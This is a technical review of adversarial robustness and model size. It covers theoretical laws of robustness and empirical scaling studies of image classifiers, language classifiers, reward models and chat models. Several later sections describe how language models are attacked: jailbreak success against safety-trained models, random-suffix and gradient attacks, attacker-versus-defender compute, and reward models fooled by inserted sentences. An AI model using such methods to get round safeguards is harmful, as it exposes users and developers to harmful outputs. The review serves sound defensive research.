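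A model with n parameters can usually fit n data points, just as n unknowns are usually enough to solve n equations. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a smooth fit takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions. They make three assumptions:

- The labels contain noise. Even the best possible predictor then has a mean squared error of σ², and a network can get below this on its training data only by memorising some of the noise.
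- The inputs follow a distribution with strong concentration of measure, called isoperimetry, or a mixture of such distributions. Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere both qualify.
- The network has p parameters of limited size, and its output changes smoothly as they change.

With high probability, every such network whose training error is at most σ² − ε then satisfies

L ≳ (ε/σ) √(nd/p),

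where ≳ hides constant and logarithmic factors.

Ignoring these factors, a network with 50,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images with 3,072 values each would have an L of at least about 55. If it fits labels of −1 and 1 exactly, the slope argument can guarantee a safe distance of at most 1/55, or 0.018, on data scaled so that typical inputs are about 1 apart. Reducing L to about 1 would take about 150 million parameters. These figures show only how the quantities scale, because the constants in the proof are loose, and the simplest version of the proof multiplies the bound by 1/100.

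The noise assumption is realistic, since *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in widely used data sets are wrong. But the law doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise, so early stopping could avoid the need for a large network, as Bubeck and Sellke note. Training a small network to imitate a large, robust one doesn't avoid that need, because the small network is subject to nearly the same bound.

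### Why a small, smooth network cannot memorise noise

The proof asks how likely a given function is to fit random labels by luck. In the simplest case, the labels are −1 or 1 at random and the fit is exact. Leaving out constants, the argument has four steps:

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. Isoperimetry makes its output nearly constant across most inputs, so it can take at least one of the values −1 and 1 with a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
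2. About half of the n random labels require that rare value. The probability that the function fits all of them is about e^(−nd/L²).
3. For a collection of N such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N times as large.
4. A network with p parameters of limited size can represent infinitely many functions, but a finite grid with ln N of about p approximates all of them. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L².

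Solving the last condition for L gives the law.

The limit on parameter size matters because one enormous number could, in principle, encode the choice among a vast list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that breaks the law in this way. Shmalo (2026) proves in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that two-layer networks don't need the limit if their units are ReLUs or similar piecewise-linear functions. Each ReLU creates a crease along a hyperplane, and creases on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. If the network's function has Lipschitz constant L, no crease can change the slope by more than 2L, however large the weights are. To fit n data points with noisy labels, a network with m units must have L of at least about √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, so a smooth fit takes roughly one unit per data point.

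### Estimates for real image collections

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. In those experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the dimension is taken to be all 784 pixels, the law would require 47 million parameters. But the digits vary in far fewer directions, and an effective dimension of 15 to 150 gives 1 to 9 million. That range is closer to the experimental results than the 60,000 parameters expected for fitting the data alone.

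ImageNet has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each, and Bubeck and Sellke assumed that its effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than the number of values per image. Under the law, a robust network would then need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had trained for robustness at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so they may have been fragile because they were too small.

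This conclusion depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would require only 560 million parameters, within the range of existing networks. They note that the relevant figure could be higher because data confined to a sphere of radius r behave as if they had d/r² dimensions. With a radius of 0.1, the 40 dimensions would count as 4,000, and the requirement would rise to 56 billion parameters. Nobody has measured the right radius for ImageNet.

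The comparison also mixes different quantities. The law concerns training error and straight-line distance, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on new images when each pixel could change by only a limited amount. Bubeck and Sellke call the whole exercise highly speculative.

### Data with weaker concentration

The factor d in the law comes from isoperimetry, so the required size falls when the data are less concentrated. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) studies distributions in which large deviations become exponentially rare, a slower decline than for a Gaussian. For networks with many more parameters than data points, the bound on L is then weaker by a factor of about √(n/p), and for some distributions this weakening is unavoidable. A smooth fit might then need only about n√d parameters. In 3,072 dimensions, that is about 55 times as many as plain fitting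 needs, rather than 3,072 times.

Wu and colleagues drop the assumption. They prove that, for any data within a ball of radius 1, L must be at least about ε√(n/p), which no longer depends on d. A number of parameters proportional to n might therefore be enough for robustness, though the theorem does not guarantee it. They stress that size is necessary but not sufficient.

They also report that models with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, and that 10 to 100 million are enough for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure, 20 parameters per image, doesn't distinguish between the two laws, because it also satisfies Bubeck and Sellke's if the effective dimension is about 20. The ImageNet figure is harder to reconcile with Bubeck and Sellke's estimate of at least 10 billion, but it concerns fitting the training images, while their estimate is for models that are also robust on new images.

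Wu and colleagues prove a further bound that no network can escape, whatever its size:

L ≳ ε n^(1/d).

As the number of points n in a d-dimensional ball grows, the distance between neighbours shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d). If noise gives two close neighbours different labels, any function that fits both must be steep between them. More training data can therefore make a smooth fit impossible.

This limit hardly matters for current data sets. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and doubling it would take more than 10⁹²⁴ points. In ten dimensions it grows much faster, reaching 4 for a million points. But n^(1/d) is divided by a constant of more than 700 in the theorem, so even in ten dimensions the bound on L exceeds 1 only beyond 10²⁸ points.

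### From training points to new inputs

The law concerns the fit to the training data, and a network can satisfy it without being useful on other inputs. Bubeck and Sellke show this indirectly in their proof that about nd parameters are enough. Their example is a function that has a smooth bump of height −1 or 1 at each training point and is zero at distances of 1 or more from all of them. It needs only the d coordinates and the label of each point, which is n(d + 1) numbers in total. But if the inputs are random points on a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every new input is more than 1 away from all the training points, so the function outputs zero and does not classify it.

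Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between the law and robustness on new data as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step towards solving it. They let an attacker move each input by up to ρ and measure the resulting squared error. On the training data, this robust error is at most

(√(ordinary training error) + Lρ)²,

while on new data it is at least σ². For example, if σ² is 0.25 and a network fits its training labels perfectly with an L of 2, an attacker with a ρ of 0.1 can raise the training error only to 0.04. The error on new data is still at least 0.25.

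Good robust performance in training can therefore be misleading. This gap arises because nobody can predict the noise in new labels, and it would exist even without an attack. More and colleagues then derive lower limits on L. Across all smooth functions, the limit still grows like n^(1/d), as in the result by Wu and colleagues. Among functions with low robust error, it also depends on ρ. Neither limit contains the number of parameters, so this work does not show whether larger networks are more robust on new data.

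Von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. In their version of the law, a classifier with p ≥ n parameters that fits the noise has an average distance of at most about √(p/(nd)). They prove this for finite families of classifiers, such as networks that store their weights with limited precision. With about as many parameters as data points, the upper bound is about 1/√d, or 0.018 for inputs with 3,072 dimensions.

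Extra parameters raise this limit, but they don't always increase the distance. If the data form a single concentrated cloud and each label covers half of it, concentration of measure keeps the average distance near 1/√d for a classifier of any size. More parameters can help when the classes form separate clusters, because the boundary can then run between the clusters, with small pockets around the mislabelled training points.

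### Random networks are fragile at almost any width

A small change to the input can flip the label of a randomly initialized network, even one with many parameters. A random linear function f(x) = w·x shows why. When the dimension d is large, w is nearly perpendicular to any fixed input x, so the output's magnitude is typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. The slope is ‖w‖, so the input only has to move about ‖x‖/√d to change the output's sign. For 3,072 dimensions, this is 1.8% of the input's length.

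*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves nearly the same distance for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. It also proves that following the gradient finds the change. Unlike the theorems based on concentration of measure, this one holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists.

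Later proofs removed most of the restrictions on width. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, show that networks with a fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths are almost linear around a typical input. Their result excluded exponentially wide networks. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, prove that these are no more robust. For networks of any large width and many kinds of unit, a single step along the gradient is enough to change the sign of the output. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the result to convolutional networks of any width and fixed depth.

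Depth can remove the effect. Bartlett and colleagues show that some very deep random networks give nearly the same output for every input, so an attacker can barely change the output. However, these networks also cannot classify inputs.

These theorems use the prediction-change definition of an adversarial example, because a random network has not been trained to give correct answers. They also do not cover trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, with every image scaled to a length of 28. For most images, they found an input within a few units that the network labeled differently, not far above the distance of 1 that their theorem suggests for random networks. One reason may be the effect that Melamed and colleagues describe, in which training leaves the random initial weights unchanged in directions where the data have no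 component.

### Training can miss a robust solution

Training may leave a large network non-robust even when other weights would make it robust. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks trained on inputs that are nearly perpendicular to each other.

Suppose there are 250 perpendicular training inputs in 1,000 dimensions, half in each class. Each has length √1000, or about 31.6. A robust network can give each input its own unit, which stays off for all the others. Its slope near each training input is small, and changing the input's label takes a step of at least 7.9. A second network uses only two units, one that responds to every input in the first class and one that does the same for the second. It gives the same outputs on the training data, but a step slightly longer than 2 in the right direction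 changes the label. That direction is the same for every training input, apart from its sign.

Training tends to favour solutions like the two-unit network because their weights are smaller. The squared weights add up to about 1.4 for the two-unit network and 500 for the robust one. With common loss functions, gradient descent with very small steps moves the weights towards the smallest ones that give every training example a margin of at least 1, or at least towards a point that meets the necessary conditions for solving that problem. Vardi and colleagues prove that every such point is fragile on these data. For m training inputs, a change of length about √(d/m) is enough to change the classification, compared with about √d for the robust network.

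The theorem holds for every width and every starting point, as long as training fits all the data. A network with thousands of spare units could represent the robust solution, but training would still lead to a fragile one. The harmful direction depends only on the training data, so the same change to an input also fools other networks trained on the same data. This matches the universal and transferable attacks described earlier.

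The main restriction is that the training set can have at most about a third as many examples as dimensions, even if the inputs are exactly perpendicular. Vardi and colleagues relax this by counting only the examples that end up exactly at the margin. In experiments with many more examples than dimensions, the same kind of change still altered almost all the labels, and the size of the change did not depend on the network's width.

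A preference for large margins may guarantee only limited robustness. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, gives a lower limit on the distance to an error. But that limit can be far below the distance that another network would achieve. Robustness also depends on the network's design. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026), Min and Vidal proved that replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version leads training to robust solutions when the data form clusters.

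### Why a bound on slope is not a bound on volume

None of these theorems determines how much of the input space is unsafe. A network that gives the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero and no decision boundary, but it mislabels half the inputs if there are two equally common classes.

A large Lipschitz constant can come from a single steep place, so it does not imply a large unsafe region either. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small. The law still requires such a function to be steep somewhere, but the steep places can have almost no probability under the data distribution.

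The law is also hard to apply to language models. Von Berg and colleagues note that the self-attention in these models does not in general have a finite Lipschitz constant, and they consider their own version of the law well suited to such models because it does not use this constant. Their version still applies only to a model that fits the noise in its training data. They describe current language models as large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, but a model trained on most of its text only once may not do so, and the law would then set no minimum size for it. The law also concerns errors on labelled data, and a harmful reply can be an accurate continuation of the prompt.

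## What do experiments show as models grow?

Most experiments on networks of different sizes measure how far inputs are from an error, or how much effort an attacker needs to find one. Only a few estimate the share of inputs that cause errors. Larger image classifiers have usually been more robust by all these measures, though the gains are small for the extra computation they require. In language models, size alone has helped on some tasks and not on others.

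### Image classifiers under deliberate attack

Robust accuracy is mainly a measure of distance, because it counts the test images with no known error within a fixed limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how it depends on network size and training data. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images made to resemble CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula to the networks' loss, which combined performance on ordinary and attacked images. For artificial images of perfect quality, it is

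L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but E remains however large both become.

With good artificial images, the formula implies that network size (N) and the number of images (D) should grow at about the same rate, so ten times as much computation should go into a network about three times as large and about three times as many images. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount, a network of 79 million parameters reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network. The team's best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images.

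The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching the team's estimate of human performance, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is up to a billion times the compute used to train the best network, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

The human estimate comes from three members of the research team, who classified the 2,629 test images on which the best network failed under attack. Their average accuracy over all 10,000 test images was 90.46%, assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly. The attack was aimed at the network, and one aimed at people might fool them more often, so this figure is not a measure of human robust accuracy.

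The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer matched their labels. In 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same wrong label as the network. Changes within the 8/255 limit can therefore alter what a picture this small shows. Under the error-region definition from the first section, a network is right to label such an image by what it now shows. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Part of the predicted ceiling may therefore be due to invalid test images rather than to the networks.

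Progress on this test has since stalled. The 73.71% result still ranks first on the public leaderboard RobustBench, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. A modified version of the same network scored 75.28% in the standard test, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%. The best known result for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is 42.66%, from RobustBench's entry for a 2023 network.

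The leaderboard also lists four networks of different sizes trained with the same 2021 method and a million extra artificial images. From smallest to largest, their robust accuracies are 56.66%, 60.73%, 64.20% and 64.58%. Larger networks were more robust, but the last increase in size added less than half a percentage point. An ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero, so training matters far more than size here.

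### Image classifiers under random and fixed changes

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, come closer to measuring the share of inputs that are unsafe. They tested 36 image models, with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on photographs altered by random colour changes, overlaid geometric patterns and other means. Because they did not use gradients to search for the worst change to each image, the failure rate estimates how often a model errs under a stated distribution of altered images. In most cases, the rate counts only images that the model had classified correctly before the change.

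The average failure rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The best model, DINOv2-G, has 1.1 billion parameters and failed on 10.3% of the altered images, while some of the smallest failed on nearly half. The straight-line trend can't continue indefinitely, since the failure rate would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters.

The effect of data is harder to separate from that of size, because larger models usually had more training images. Without accounting for size, the researchers found that ten times as much data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 points lower. When they fitted size and data together, the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points, while the effect of size stayed at 12.5 points. The quality of the data may matter more than the quantity. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million selected images, did slightly better than models trained on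 about 155 times as many.

People still coped better with the patterns than models did. Six volunteers classified at least 93% of the images correctly at every level of difficulty, while even the best models classified only about 87% correctly at the hardest level. In a separate experiment, a ResNet50 trained on images with such patterns resisted patterns with new shapes, but not patterns in new colours.

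### Language classifiers from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of size in language models. It measures search effort, meaning how often an attack succeeds with a given amount of computation and how much computation it needs to reach a given success rate. It tests two families of models. The Pythia models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after conversion into classifiers, and all were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on far more text.

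Six of the seven tasks were classification:

- Spam: decide whether an email is spam.
- IMDB: decide whether a film review is positive.
- Helpful: choose the conversation in which an assistant is more helpful.
- Harmless: choose the conversation in which an assistant is more harmless.
- PasswordMatch: decide whether two passwords are the same.
- WordLength: decide which of two words is longer.

The seventh, StrongREJECT, tested whether chat models would answer harmful requests that they had previously refused, with GPT-4o as the judge. The classification tasks don't require a definition of harm, because each text has a correct label. The attacker could add a short string to the text but could not change its correct label. The researchers counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a small model's ordinary mistakes did not count as successful attacks.

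Larger models that had not been trained against attacks were not reliably harder to fool. On IMDB, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on WordLength. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam. These results are consistent with the law of robustness, which sets a minimum size for a smooth fit but doesn't guarantee that a larger network will be smooth.

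StrongREJECT was the exception, where larger models were consistently more robust. But unlike the classifiers, these chat models had received safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones learned more from it.

More computation helped the attacker in a predictable way. If κ is the computation spent on an attack, the success rate roughly followed

cκᵃ / (1 + cκᵃ),

where c and a are fitted constants. When success is rare, it grows in proportion to κᵃ. When success is common, the share of texts that still resist shrinks in proportion to κ^(−a), a power law like those for repeated jailbreak attempts. Larger models always cost more to attack in absolute terms, because each attempt requires running the model. To allow for this, the researchers divided the cost of an attack by the cost of the model's original training. By that measure, success usually rose more slowly against larger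 models, but not for every combination of task, model family and attack.

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had already found that the effect of size depends on the task. Its attack replaced words with similar ones. The table shows how accurate five models from the T5 family were under this attack. This accuracy measures search effort because it depends on how well one method finds errors.

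| Parameters | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | MRPC paraphrases | AGNews topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 13% | 24% | 3% | 36% |
| 220 million | 4% | 12% | 6% | 54% |
| 770 million | 15% | 5% | 20% | 66% |
| 3 billion | 33% | 16% | 11% | 73% |
| 11 billion | 31% | 22% | 7% | 85% |

On AGNews, accuracy rose with every increase in model size, but on SST-2 the smallest model did best and the middle one worst. Testing only one of these tasks could therefore have given a misleading picture of how much size helps.

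The study also reports the share of words that the attack had to replace, which is a measure of distance. On IMDB, this share rose from 9% for the smallest T5 model to 13% for the largest. For the OPT family it rose from 4% to 7%, although attacks on OPT models succeeded much less often than those on T5 models. A model family can therefore resist more attacks than another even if the successful attacks on it replace fewer words.

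### Random endings as a rough measure of volume

In their weakest attack, Howe and colleagues added ten tokens, chosen uniformly at random from the vocabulary, to the end of a text and checked whether the label changed. If it did not, they drew ten new tokens, up to a limit of 1,280 draws. This baseline comes closer than the rest of the study to measuring a volume, because the draws sample a clearly defined set of inputs without guidance from the model.

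Suppose a share p of all possible endings changes the label of a text. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance that at least one of 1,280 draws changes the label is 12% if p is 0.01%, 50% if p is 0.054%, and over 99% if p is 0.5%. The success rate over many texts therefore shows roughly what fraction of them have a p above 0.05% to 0.1%.

Random endings gave results as mixed as those for the stronger attacks. Larger Pythia models were often harder to attack this way, but not reliably. With more draws, attack success generally rose more slowly against larger models on five tasks and faster on WordLength.

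These results don't give the unsafe share itself. A 50% success rate after 1,280 draws could mean that every text has a p of 0.054%, or that half the texts change label with almost any ending and the other half with none. The average share would be nearly a thousand times larger in the second case. The success rate after a single draw would distinguish the two cases because it equals the average p, but the paper charts the baseline's success against size and computation and doesn't convert the charts into shares. A slower rise in the success rate doesn't determine the share either, because the rate can start higher and rise more slowly.

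The baseline also covers a very small part of the input space. Every input is an ordinary text plus ten random tokens, so the experiment doesn't test other texts, longer additions or fluent wording. The failure it measures is a wrong label from a classifier. For a chat model, p would be the share of endings that lead to a harmful reply, and that share could change quite differently as models grow.

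Fixing the errors that random endings reveal still leaves other errors. When the researchers trained the smallest models on random endings, the success rate of a gradient-based attack fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained less protection from the same training.

### Reward models, where the measures disagree

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) report figures for random additions. They tested reward models, which score replies and help to train chat models, in three sizes from one family, Skywork-Reward-V2. All three were trained on 26 million pairs of better and worse replies. As far as the researchers know, none had been trained to resist attacks.

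In one test, researchers inserted a random, unrelated sentence into a good reply and counted how often the score rose. This estimates the share of inputs that are unsafe under a stated distribution. In another, they searched for small spelling and word changes that would make a bad reply score higher than a good one. The number of edits required reflects both the distance to such an input and the effort put into the search.

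| Parameters | Random insertions that raised the score | Searches that succeeded | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.46% | 86.0% | 198 |
| 3 billion | 0.56% | 57.3% | 347 |
| 8 billion | 2.01% | 84.0% | 215 |

The biggest model's unsafe share was more than four times the smallest model's. The search was hardest against the middle model, and so were two other kinds of search. From 1 to 3 billion parameters, the unsafe share rose slightly while the search became much harder, so neither measure can replace the other.

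Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the study counted any rise in the score, however slight, as a failure. But it does show that a larger and more accurate model is not automatically more robust. Howe and colleagues cite a more striking example from Go, where simple attacks work even against programs that play better than any person.

Training had a larger effect than size. A separate reward model with 3 billion parameters gave higher scores to 2.33% of replies with random insertions. Training on such insertions reduced this to 0.03% but did not make the model robust in general, since searches for small edits still succeeded at least 85% of the time.

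Measured robustness also depends on the amount of search. Tamber and colleagues compared an ordinary retriever, a model that finds relevant documents, with a version trained to resist small edits. A search limited to about 8,000 candidate texts succeeded in 72% of cases against the ordinary version and 9% against the trained one. With 16 times as many candidates, the success rates rose to 99.7% and 78%. An evaluator who ran only the smaller search would have thought the trained version nearly secure.

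### Attackers and defenders with growing budgets

Adversarial training improved every model Howe and colleagues tried. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting texts to a growing collection, and trained the model on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes, and accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

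Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because each round required more. Large models that started out more robust kept their advantage, but it did not grow during training, because the attack success rate fell at a similar pace for all sizes.

Larger models generalised better to a modest change in the attack. When the attacker's text appeared slightly before the end of the input instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their protection, while some small models stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the text came at the beginning.

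The researchers calculated how much compute an attacker needed per text to succeed 2% of the time, and how this grew as the defender used more compute for adversarial training. For every model size, the attacker's compute grew more slowly than the defender's. If it grew as the square root of the defender's, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would only double the compute needed for an attack. The attacker's advantage was even greater with a kind of attack that the training had not covered.

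The attacker's advantage narrowed as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. They extrapolate from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, using one main attack method and one defence method. Better attacks or more efficient adversarial training could shift the balance between attacker and defender.

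The defender's and attacker's compute are also not directly comparable, because the defender trains the model once while the attacker spends compute on each text. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker has to try about 50 texts for each success, so the comparison understates the compute attacks need. But an attacker who finds one string that works on many texts can reuse it, which reduces the compute per text.

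### Longer reasoning at run time

Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A developer can let them do so for longer without changing their size or weights, but their replies can change, and so can the unsafe set. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues as evidence that this extra computation can reliably improve robustness. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, cite the same study for the finding that more reasoning lowers attack success rates, and add that attackers also benefit from extra computation.

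A lower success rate for a given set of attacks is evidence that unsafe inputs are harder to find with those attacks. The unsafe share of inputs may have shrunk, or the known attacks may just no longer reach it. Reasoning has not removed the problem either. In the tests by Kapoor and colleagues described earlier, most searches against a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 found a successful attack. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, GPT 5.1, set to a high level of reasoning, gave the top relevance score to a medical text that opened with an unrelated call for violence. A single example does not give a failure rate, but it shows that a model can miss an obvious insertion even after long reasoning.

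### Why comparisons between real systems are difficult

Panfilov and colleagues found that attacks by one language model on another become much less successful once the target is more capable than the attacker. More capable models tend to be newer and to have had more safety training, so comparing released models can't isolate the effect of size. Four early Llama models were much more robust than expected for their capability, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training.

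The Pythia and Qwen2.5 models also differ in their training data. The Pythia models all learned from the same text, which makes them well suited to a study of size, but they are much weaker than current systems. The Qwen2.5 models are closer to systems in use, but their developer has not released the training data, and larger models generated much of it. Howe and colleagues suspect this is one reason robustness varied less with size in the Qwen2.5 models.

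Newer models also often accept longer inputs, and Fort's measurements suggest that an attacker who controls more input can dictate more output. Howe and colleagues cite a study in which attacks on leading models succeeded more often as the prompts grew longer. They note that the cause is unclear, because the longer prompts also contained more examples of bad behaviour.

Commercial systems also add filters that check prompts and replies. A filter can make harmful replies harder to obtain without changing the model, so an attack success rate for the whole system does not measure the model alone. Developers' figures for effort do not isolate the model either. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of automated searching on one release, but that figure does not show how much more effort the release required than a smaller model would have. Refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks can favour newer models,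 as noted earlier.

A more capable model can do more harm when it complies. Panfilov and colleagues cite evidence that weak models often fail to produce harmful replies because they lack the ability. Suppose a small model complies with 20% of harmful requests but gives useful answers to only a tenth of those, or 2% of all harmful requests. A larger model complies with only 5% but gives useful answers to four fifths of those, or 4% of the total. The unsafe set has then shrunk if the judge counts all compliant replies, but grown if it counts only useful ones.
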